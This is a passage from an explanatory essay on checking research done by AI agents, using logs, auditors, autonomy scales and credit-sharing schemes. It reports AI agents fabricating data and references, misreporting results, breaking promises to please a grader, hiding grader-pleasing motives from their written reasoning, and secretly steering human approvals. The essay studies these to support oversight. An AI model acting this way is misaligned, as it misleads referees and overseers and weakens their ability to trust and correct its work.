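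The researchers used Fisher's exact test to calculate how often an improvement this large would appear by chance if the logs and code did not help. They report a probability below one in ten million for each of the four faults. This seems too strong, because on favourable benchmarks the auditor went from 115 correct answers out of 200 to 145, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about twice in a thousand tries. The probability for all 800 projects combined is well below one in ten million, so there is little doubt that the extra material helped.

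If 10 of every 100 submitted papers had a particular fault, the auditor would catch about eight of them and wrongly flag 27 others, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be right. If its errors on the four faults were independent, a faultless paper checked for all four would get at least one false flag about 77% of the time. A referee could use the flags to decide where to look, but a flag alone would not justify rejecting a paper.

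The experiment covers only two systems, both now old, and only machine-learning research. The auditor also knew which fault to look for, which a referee would not. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and the researchers planted data leakage, the fault for which the logs and code helped most. These limits mostly concern the size of the benefit and do not weaken the basic argument that a paper cannot reveal a substitution or failed experiment it doesn't mention.

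Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with any research that an AI system carried out autonomously. This is less of a burden than it would be for human scientists, because an agent's software can save its log automatically, while a scientist has to stop work to write up a notebook.

### Tests on newer agents

The 2026 study closest to a replication is *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues. In it, three general-purpose agents each wrote 39 computer science papers: Codex (GPT-5.4), Claude Code (Opus 4.6) and Kimi Code (K2.5). An AI reviewer that saw only the papers gave Claude Code's an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as it gave human submissions to ICLR 2025. AI reviewers that could also see the code and logs gave all three agents lower scores, by 0.85 points for Claude Code, 0.86 for Kimi Code and 0.42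 for Codex.

The reviewers in the two conditions were different systems, so some of the drop may have come from stricter reviewers. The paper-only reviewer was also weak, since it scored ICLR's accepted papers only 0.25 points above its rejected ones, a gap that was 1.52 points for human reviewers. The study's stronger evidence comes from people who compared each paper with the agent's files:

| Agent | Papers whose results did not match the agent's files | Papers with invented references |
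|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5% | 8% |
| Claude Code | 31% | 36% |
| Kimi Code | 77% | 72% |

A referee can find an invented reference by looking it up, but needs the agent's files to find an invented result. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. All three models now have successors, so that verdict may not hold for today's best agents.

Auditors have improved too. In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) recruited 17 AI researchers to label research integrity violations in the full records of 60 agent runs. Their auditor uses two models from different companies. The first proposes violations, and the second checks them and looks for any the first missed. About 87% of the auditor's findings matched a violation the experts had labelled, and it found 83% of the labelled violations, for an F1 of 0.85. This is not directly comparable with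 the 0.75 from 2025, because Siow and colleagues counted individual violations, while Luo and colleagues asked one yes-or-no question about each project.

When Siow and colleagues ran this auditor on 300 new runs by six combinations of agent software and model, it found violations in 299 of them, an average of 13 per run. Misreported results and exaggerated contributions made up 58% of the violations. The researchers deliberately left test answers accessible and time limits unenforced to see which agents would break the rules. Agents in a locked-down system would have fewer opportunities to do so. If the auditor was as accurate as before, about 500 of its 3,964 findings were wrong. Even so, exaggeration seems normal in these agents' papers.

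A third study, *Automating ML for Science* (2026), found no misconduct in its main sample of 40 runs, each checked by auditors from three model families. The difference is probably due largely to what each study counted. Siow and colleagues looked for 14 kinds of violation, including overstated claims, while these auditors looked for four kinds of cheating on the evaluation. The auditors also caught the cheating in all five runs where the researchers already knew of it. This is encouraging, but an auditor that catches only 60% of such cases would still catch all five about one time in 13.

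*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises a study in which automated checkers with access to logs caught nearly all the planted cases where experiments failed to run properly, but fewer of the cases where the paper and code disagreed. False positives are also hard to define. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) examined 20 flags that an auditor had raised on scientific code that passed its tests. Some pointed to real differences between the code and its written description, and others to contradictions in the benchmark's instructions.

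These tools may help human referees most when they support the referees' own judgment. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that runs a paper's code and reports whether the results support the claims. In a study of 36 papers, reviewers with these reports found an average of 9.4 problems per paper, compared with 5.6 without them, and took 74% less time. Finding more problems does not necessarily make a review better, but the time saved would matter to any conference short of reviewers.

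### Agents that learn to please their judge

Judging an agent only by its output is riskier when training has taught it what its judges reward. Developers improve many models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do the task well, as the developers hope, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce that. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things, so nobody can tell them apart by their work.

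Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise it had made to its supervisor.

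| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. It kept its promise in 91% of the runs in which it thought honesty would be rewarded, so a judge who had seen only those runs would have considered it trustworthy. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend toward greater sensitivity on average across 14 coding tests, which used harmless style choices such as single or double quotation marks, although the strength of the trend varied between tests.

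These were unreleased versions of an older model, and none of them wrote a research paper. But a referee is a kind of grader. If a company trained a research agent on scores from referees who saw only its papers, leaving out an awkward experiment could raise the score as much as doing a better one. Giving the referees logs and code would change what the training rewards, but an agent could still learn to satisfy a careless auditor.

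There is some evidence that newer models behave this way too. Højmark and colleagues cite a test by the evaluation organisation METR, which detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

### Whether written reasoning shows the real reasons

An agent's log often includes the reasoning that the model writes out as it works. This can show why the agent did something, as in the Agent Laboratory run where the model gave speed as its reason for making up data. But the written reasoning may leave out what actually drove a choice.

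In Højmark and colleagues' tests designed to reveal grader-pleasing, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of runs but acted to please it in 39% to 42%. So in at least about a sixth of the runs where the model acted to please the grader, it did not write about the grader. They also cite Anthropic's research on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of being graded in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the instructions nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

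This problem may be getting worse. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

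One response is to look inside the model. An LLM represents its intermediate steps as large arrays of numbers, and Anthropic has trained Claude to translate these into text. Explaining neural networks completely has proved difficult, and Lindsey's team announced in December that it was putting less emphasis on that goal and more on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

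A journal could not use these tools yet, because it would need access to the model's internal activity, which companies rarely give outsiders. A model also produces the translation, so somebody would have to check that too.

An auditor can find many faults without knowing the agent's motives. If the code loads an artificial dataset and the paper names a different one, the paper is wrong. Motives matter more for choices that could be innocent, such as reporting one reasonable score instead of another, but even then a journal can ask for both scores without deciding why one was missing. So the most valuable parts of a log are probably the commands and their results, while the written reasoning is useful for suggesting what to check.

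### Runs too long to read

Siow and colleagues' experts labelled 60 runs, which averaged 797 steps each. At a minute per step, a referee would need more than 13 hours to read one. The longest of the other 300 runs used tools such as search or code execution 2,816 times. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) reports that evaluators of an earlier version of The AI Scientist spent hours tracing one contradiction through its code and logs, which took nearly as much effort as doing the research. The paper argues that an agent's work should count as auditable only if checking it takes far less effort than producing it.

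AI auditors can read the whole log, but how well they do it depends on the model and the method. When Siow and colleagues replaced the second of their two models with a weaker one from the same company, the share of the experts' violations that the auditor found fell by 29 percentage points. It fell further, to 23%, when they also removed the first model, which reads the log one segment at a time.

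The organisation of the log also affects how accurately auditors can check claims. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test in which the same auditors checked 50 claims from each of three research agents. They were more accurate with DiscoveryAgent's records, which track where results came from, than with the Kosmos agent's notebooks and transcripts or a coding agent's single folder of logs, code and data. Some auditing models lost much more accuracy than others on the less organised records. The result is unsurprising, but DiscoveryAgent's developers ran the comparison themselves, so an independent test would be useful.

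Journals could therefore ask for both the log and a guide to it. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes that a reviewer should be able to click on a sentence in a paper and see the code, command and log entry behind it. A referee with an hour could then check the three or four results that matter most. The guide would also expose unsupported claims, as long as someone checked that each link led to the right evidence.

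A complete and well-organised log can still describe bad research. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) points out that a record may accurately document the use of a biased benchmark. Somebody who knows the field has to notice the bias.

### Runs that nobody reports

The log of one run does not show how many other runs there were. If a researcher starts an agent 20 times and submits the most impressive paper with its full log, every entry may be accurate and the result may still be luck. Luo and colleagues found the same fault inside the agents, but here a person does the selecting. A tamper-evident log would not help, because it shows only that nobody changed that record.

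Outsiders usually cannot see even the record of the run that succeeded. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems and found that 20 had released their code, but only nine had released execution logs or the random starting numbers needed to repeat a run exactly. Other people can try a system if they have its code, but without the original logs they cannot tell whether a published result was typical of what the system produced at the time.

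Zhang and colleagues set a good example by fixing the number of attempts at three per agent and topic, and releasing all 117 papers with their code and logs. Readers can see the failures and calculate how often each agent succeeded. Few researchers have much reason to publish their failures unless a journal requires it, and even then the journal would have trouble finding out about runs that an author left out.

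It would help if researchers registered their planned runs with the journal or an independent registry before starting them, and then accounted for every one. Tao similarly wanted AI companies to disclose their methods before the olympiad. Researchers could still run the agent privately before registering, so registration works best for a new test that they cannot try in advance. The journal could also rerun the agent's final method on data that neither the agent nor the researchers had seen. If the reported score was the luckiest of 20 runs, it would probably fall back towards the average, and the journal would not need to know about the other 19.

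## Dividing credit between people and AI in research

A complete log of an agent's run can show what the agent did, but it may leave out the people who chose the question and decided which result to submit. Anyone assigning credit needs to know about them too. In 2025, researchers who put AI-written papers through review at two venues had to explain how much people had contributed.

### Two trials of AI-written papers

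*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which three of the 43 submissions to an ICLR workshop came from the AI system of the same name. ICLR's leaders and the workshop's organisers had agreed to the experiment in advance. Reviewers knew that some papers might be AI-generated and could decline to review them, but did not know which ones were. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The researchers withdrew the successful paper, as they had promised beforehand, because the field had not decided whether purely AI-generated research belongs in the scientific record.

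Nobody edited the system's text, code or results, but people made several choices that affected which papers were submitted. The researchers gave the system the workshop's theme, and it proposed about 20 ideas. They then changed its instructions to get more practical topics, and it proposed about 20 more. They picked three of these ideas, had the system carry out each one several times, and submitted the best paper from each set.

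Yamada and colleagues compare people's filtering of the system's outputs to a professor deciding which students' work is ready for review, and argue that the system produced all the submitted content. That is a fair description of the text, but a professor who found the one good paper among many would deserve some credit for it, and the trial does not show how many outputs people chose from. *Nature* later published a paper on the project. According to an editorial that The Point republished, peer review led the researchers to tone down their statements about automating the entire research process, since people had helped to filter the outputs.

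The second trial was Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes it as the first venue to require AI authorship. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, report that the conference received 315 submissions, 253 of them complete. Three LLMs reviewed each complete paper and passed 79 to human experts, and the organisers accepted 48. The experts did not see the LLMs' reviews, but they almost certainly knew that AI had led the work, since that was the purpose of the conference.

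Authors had to state whether people or AI had done most of the work at each of four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the results, and writing the paper. For each stage, they also had to state whether "most" meant at least 95%.

Authors attributed at least 95% of every stage to AI in 23.3% of submissions and 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that better work tended to involve people more, but the evidence is thin. Only about seven accepted papers were almost entirely AI's work, compared with the eleven or so expected at the same rate as submissions. Chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten. AI did most of the work at every stage in similar shares of submissions (56.7%) and accepted papers (55.3%).

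The LLM reviewers also influenced these figures by eliminating 174 papers that no human expert assessed. They did not agree closely with one another. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 4.23. On the papers that experts also scored, Gemini's scores differed from the experts' by an average of 2.73 points.

Authors estimated the percentages of AI involvement themselves, and it is unclear what 95% of a hypothesis means. An author could get different answers by counting hours, words or ideas. Authors also had a reason to exaggerate AI's share because the conference was for AI-led research, whereas at most journals they have a reason to understate it.

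### Scales of autonomy

A more specific statement would separate different kinds of contribution. Ding and colleagues, whose August 2026 survey covered 24 research systems, use five axes:

- **Initiative:** who chooses the problem or the next step.
- **Judgment:** who decides whether a result is new, valid and well enough supported.
- **Execution:** whether the system runs tools and experiments without approval of each step.
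- **Iteration:** whether it revises its hypotheses in response to results.
- **Accountability:** whether the researchers disclose logs, prompts, random starting numbers and human interventions.

A system can score highly on execution without having any judgment, and a single percentage would hide this. The last axis is about disclosure, and here the record is uneven:

| What the developers disclosed | Systems, out of 24 |
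|---|---|
| At least one point where people take part | 21 |
| Code | 20 |
| Prompts | 17 |
| How they selected results | 16 |
| Logs or random starting numbers | 9 |
| Any method of checking that results were new | 9 |

To divide the credit for a particular paper, a reader needs the prompts, the log and the selection method more than the code.

Ding and colleagues combine the axes into levels of autonomy from 0 to 5. When a second person rated ten of the systems, the two raters agreed on the level for only half of them, but they had 90% agreement on which materials the developers had released. The second rater read only abstracts, which probably explains some of the disagreement. Even so, it seems easier to agree on what developers released than on how autonomous their system was.

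Other scales use the same numbers differently. Ding and colleagues put The AI Scientist v2 at level 4 because its results feed back into its next experiments. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) puts the same system at level 2 because people still have to verify its results and decide whether to accept them. It reserves level 4 for AI that can routinely complete research without needing a person, which no current system can do. In *The Agentic Researcher*, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) use level 4 for agents that run experiments for hours or days while a researcher steers and audits them. They say this setup takes minutes to create. "Level 4" is therefore nearly meaningless unless the writer names the scale.

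Google DeepMind researchers proposed a simpler scale for mathematics in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), which describes Aletheia, an AI agent that writes, checks and revises proofs. They give each result a letter and a number. The letter shows who supplied the mathematics: H for primarily human work, C for a collaboration in which both sides were essential, and A for essentially autonomous work by AI. The number shows the result's importance, from 0 for negligible novelty to 4 for a landmark breakthrough. Rating the two separately makes it harder for a company to present an easy result as a great advance because an AI found it alone.

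They also propose a "human-AI interaction card", a short list of who did what, in order, with a link to the full prompts and outputs. The card for one paper, which gives lower bounds for a quantity used in modelling gases, has these steps:

1. The mathematicians asked about an inequality, and Gemini Deep Think proved it.
2. They asked about a harder extension, and Aletheia outlined a proof that contained the crucial ideas.
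3. They worked out the details and found new, simpler proofs for some of them.

Feng and colleagues rate this paper C2, a collaboration of publishable quality. The card explains the rating much better than a percentage would, because the AI supplied the overall strategy and people filled in the details, the reverse of what many readers would assume.

A card for a successful paper does not show the failures, though. Feng and colleagues reported theirs separately. They gave Aletheia 700 open problems from a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and graded 200 of its proposed solutions. Only 13 correctly answered the intended question, and only four of those problems yielded something apparently new. The cards for the successes do not list the people who sorted through the other answers.

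### The two Millennium proofs on the five axes

The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs are much more important than anything in Feng and colleagues' paper, which in February 2026 had no results to put at levels 3 and 4. The public record of who did what is patchy for both:

| Axis | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | OpenAI employees chose the problems and moved agents to the most promising one. **Unknown:** how the agents came to try a smooth force | Alpöge says he supplied two ideas and guided Claude to the right setting. **Unknown:** who chose most of the later steps |
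| Judgment | Lean confirmed the proof, and employees helped pass on the best ideas. **Unknown:** how much their choices mattered | Lean confirmed the proof. **Unknown:** who decided which approaches to abandon |
| Execution | Agents wrote the proof and its Lean version | Alpöge says Claude did most of the work near the end. **Unknown:** exactly which steps were his |
| Iteration | Agents exchanged messages and built on their Euler result. **Unknown:** how often people redirected them | The work took about six weeks. **Unknown:** how often Alpöge redirected Claude |
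| Accountability | A summary, and an offer to show Buckmaster and Alpöge the prompts | Lean code, a short note and a timeline that Claude compiled |

Most of the gaps are in initiative and judgment, the axes the rating depends on. The Navier–Stokes proof is an A on Feng and colleagues' scale if OpenAI's employees only allocated computing power, but a C if the agents would have failed without people passing ideas between groups. By Alpöge's account, the Riemann proof is a C because he and Claude both supplied necessary ideas.

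Nearly everything in the table comes from people with a stake in how much credit the AI gets. Feng and colleagues, who work for an AI company, point out that such companies have obvious reasons to exaggerate what AI can do in mathematics. They add that mathematicians now have a "somewhat perverse incentive" to overstate AI's part in their own work, because doing so brings publicity.

### Credit as the difference each party makes

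People would still disagree about how much each step was worth, even with a perfect record of who did what. One way to settle this is to define a contribution as the difference it made to the chance of success. Suppose a mathematician alone would solve a problem 10% of the time, an AI alone 30%, and the two together 70%.

It might seem natural to remove each party and see how far the chance falls. Without the mathematician it falls by 40 points, and without the AI by 60. But those add up to 100 points, and there are only 70 to divide. The mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953, which is to imagine the parties joining in every possible order and average what each one adds:

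| Order of joining | Person adds | AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Person first, then AI | 10 | 60 |
| AI first, then person | 40 | 30 |
| Average | 25 | 45 |

The person and the AI each get the points they could achieve alone, plus half of the extra 30 points that they achieve only by working together. This gives the person 25 points and the AI 45, so the person's share of the credit is 25 out of 70, or about 36%.

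This share depends on the AI as well as the person. If a new model could solve the problem alone 65% of the time, and the pair still succeeded 70% of the time, the person's credit for the same work would fall from 25 points to 7.5. A Shapley share is a reasonable measure of how much a person adds to the available tools, but a poor one of that person's skill.

The method's biggest problem is that a finished paper records only one success, which isn't enough to estimate any of the three probabilities. Someone would have to rerun the research many times with and without each party. Estimating the AI's 30% to within about 10 points would take around 80 runs. For Navier–Stokes, the tokens for one run would cost $6.5 million at public prices, so 80 runs would cost $520 million.

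Rerunning the person's part is even harder, because people cannot forget a solution they have seen. Researchers could test similar people on similar problems, but this would measure what such people usually add and not who deserves credit for a particular proof.

Partial reruns are more practical. Feng and colleagues took the prompts behind five papers that Aletheia had helped with and gave them to Gemini Deep Think, which used the same underlying model without Aletheia's process for checking and revising. Deep Think provided much the same help for three of the papers, though one of its results was weaker. It failed on the other two, including on the crucial question in the gas-modelling paper. This suggests that Aletheia's process made a difference to those two papers, but it does not show what the mathematicians would have achieved without any AI.

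Measuring differences can also give results that mathematicians would reject. Suppose a conversation with an AI leads someone to a key idea, but the AI contributes no mathematics. Shapley's method could give the AI a large share of the credit, since the work might never have happened without it. Feng and colleagues would still rate the work H. Their rule is closer to how mathematicians treat a colleague's chance remark, which may earn thanks in the acknowledgements but not authorship.

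### Should an AI be an author?

Under the rules that journals adopted from 2023, an AI cannot be an author however much it contributes. Feng and colleagues follow the same principle. Aletheia produced all the mathematics in one of their papers, about constants in a branch of geometry, but Tony Feng is the only author. They explain that authors are accountable for everything in a paper, including whether it credits earlier work properly, and that only people can be accountable in this way. Formal verification does not remove the need for human accountability, since Lean cannot check whether a paper cites the right earlier work.

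The ban has drawbacks. Bianchi and colleagues argue that it is difficult to study how well AI does research when journals prohibit AI authors and researchers often hide their AI use. Leaving the AI off the author list can also mislead readers. A hiring committee that saw only Feng's list of publications would naturally assume that he had done the mathematics in that paper, although the paper and its interaction card make clear that he did not.

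Every author may not need to be able to answer for the work. Journals list authors who died before publication, and no single physicist can vouch for everything in a paper with thousands of authors. A journal could list an AI as an author to show what it contributed, and require at least one person to take responsibility for the whole paper.

Listing an AI as an author would not tell readers much about what it did. All 48 papers accepted at Agents4Science had an AI as first author, and a reader could not tell from the name "GPT" whether it had proposed the hypothesis or tidied the prose. Listing AIs would also give their makers free advertising, which was one of the objections to naming models in Linux's labels. A required statement of who did what, perhaps in the form of an interaction card, would show what the AI did without either problem. Journals can then keep the author list for people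 who will take responsibility for the work.

The Navier–Stokes paper instead names OpenAI as its author. A company can correct or retract a paper, so this provides some accountability. But readers cannot tell from the author list which people checked the argument or made the decisions.

### How much AI research is automated?

AI companies now use agents for much of the work of building their next models, and governments have reason to ask how much of it people still control. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the figures that companies have published. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% six months earlier. "Leads" means that agents complete most of a task from a high-level request, while people supervise and approve the results. In more than 90% of the work, AI at least "collaborates",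 which means it does large pieces under close human direction. Anthropic said Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work it measured.

OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Like the percentages at Agents4Science, this ratio measures the amount of work, not the difference it made. It would rise if the agents spent more time on experiments that produced nothing useful, and an hour a person spent choosing the right problem could matter more than a month of agents' work.

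Pistillo and colleagues, from Apollo Research, worry more that an overall share can hide projects that run almost without people. A company might have ten research projects of ten tasks each, with AI leading 26 of the 100 tasks. AI might lead two or three tasks in every project, so that people make important decisions in all of them. Or it might lead all ten tasks in two projects and only six elsewhere. The company would report 26% either way. If the AI agents running those two projects had goals the company did not intend, they might influence the training or testing of the next model before anyone noticed.

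Pistillo and colleagues argue that the figures could hide such a project, but they do not claim to have found one. Their remedy is still sensible. They want companies to report the level of autonomy for each type of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

*ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an openly available model for mathematics and web search, already rates AI's contribution by type of task. It reports that AI reached level 4 of 5 in running experiments and deploying the model, but only level 2 in designing its architecture and learning algorithm. This breakdown is much more informative than an average, but it can still hide the fact that AI led a project from start to finish, so the flag matters too.

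All these levels depend on the assumption that a person who approves an agent's work has judged it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. The agents' influence depends on how often people would have chosen that option anyway, but the result is a reason not to treat a person's approval as proof that they judged the work.

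Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing this directly. A company could mix deliberately flawed proposals with those that agents submit for approval, then count how many of the flawed ones its staff reject. If the staff approved nearly all of them, their supervision would add very little, whatever level the company reported. This would measure part of the difference people make without rerunning any research. The results would probably overstate how well staff supervise, because people tend to be more careful when they suspect a test.
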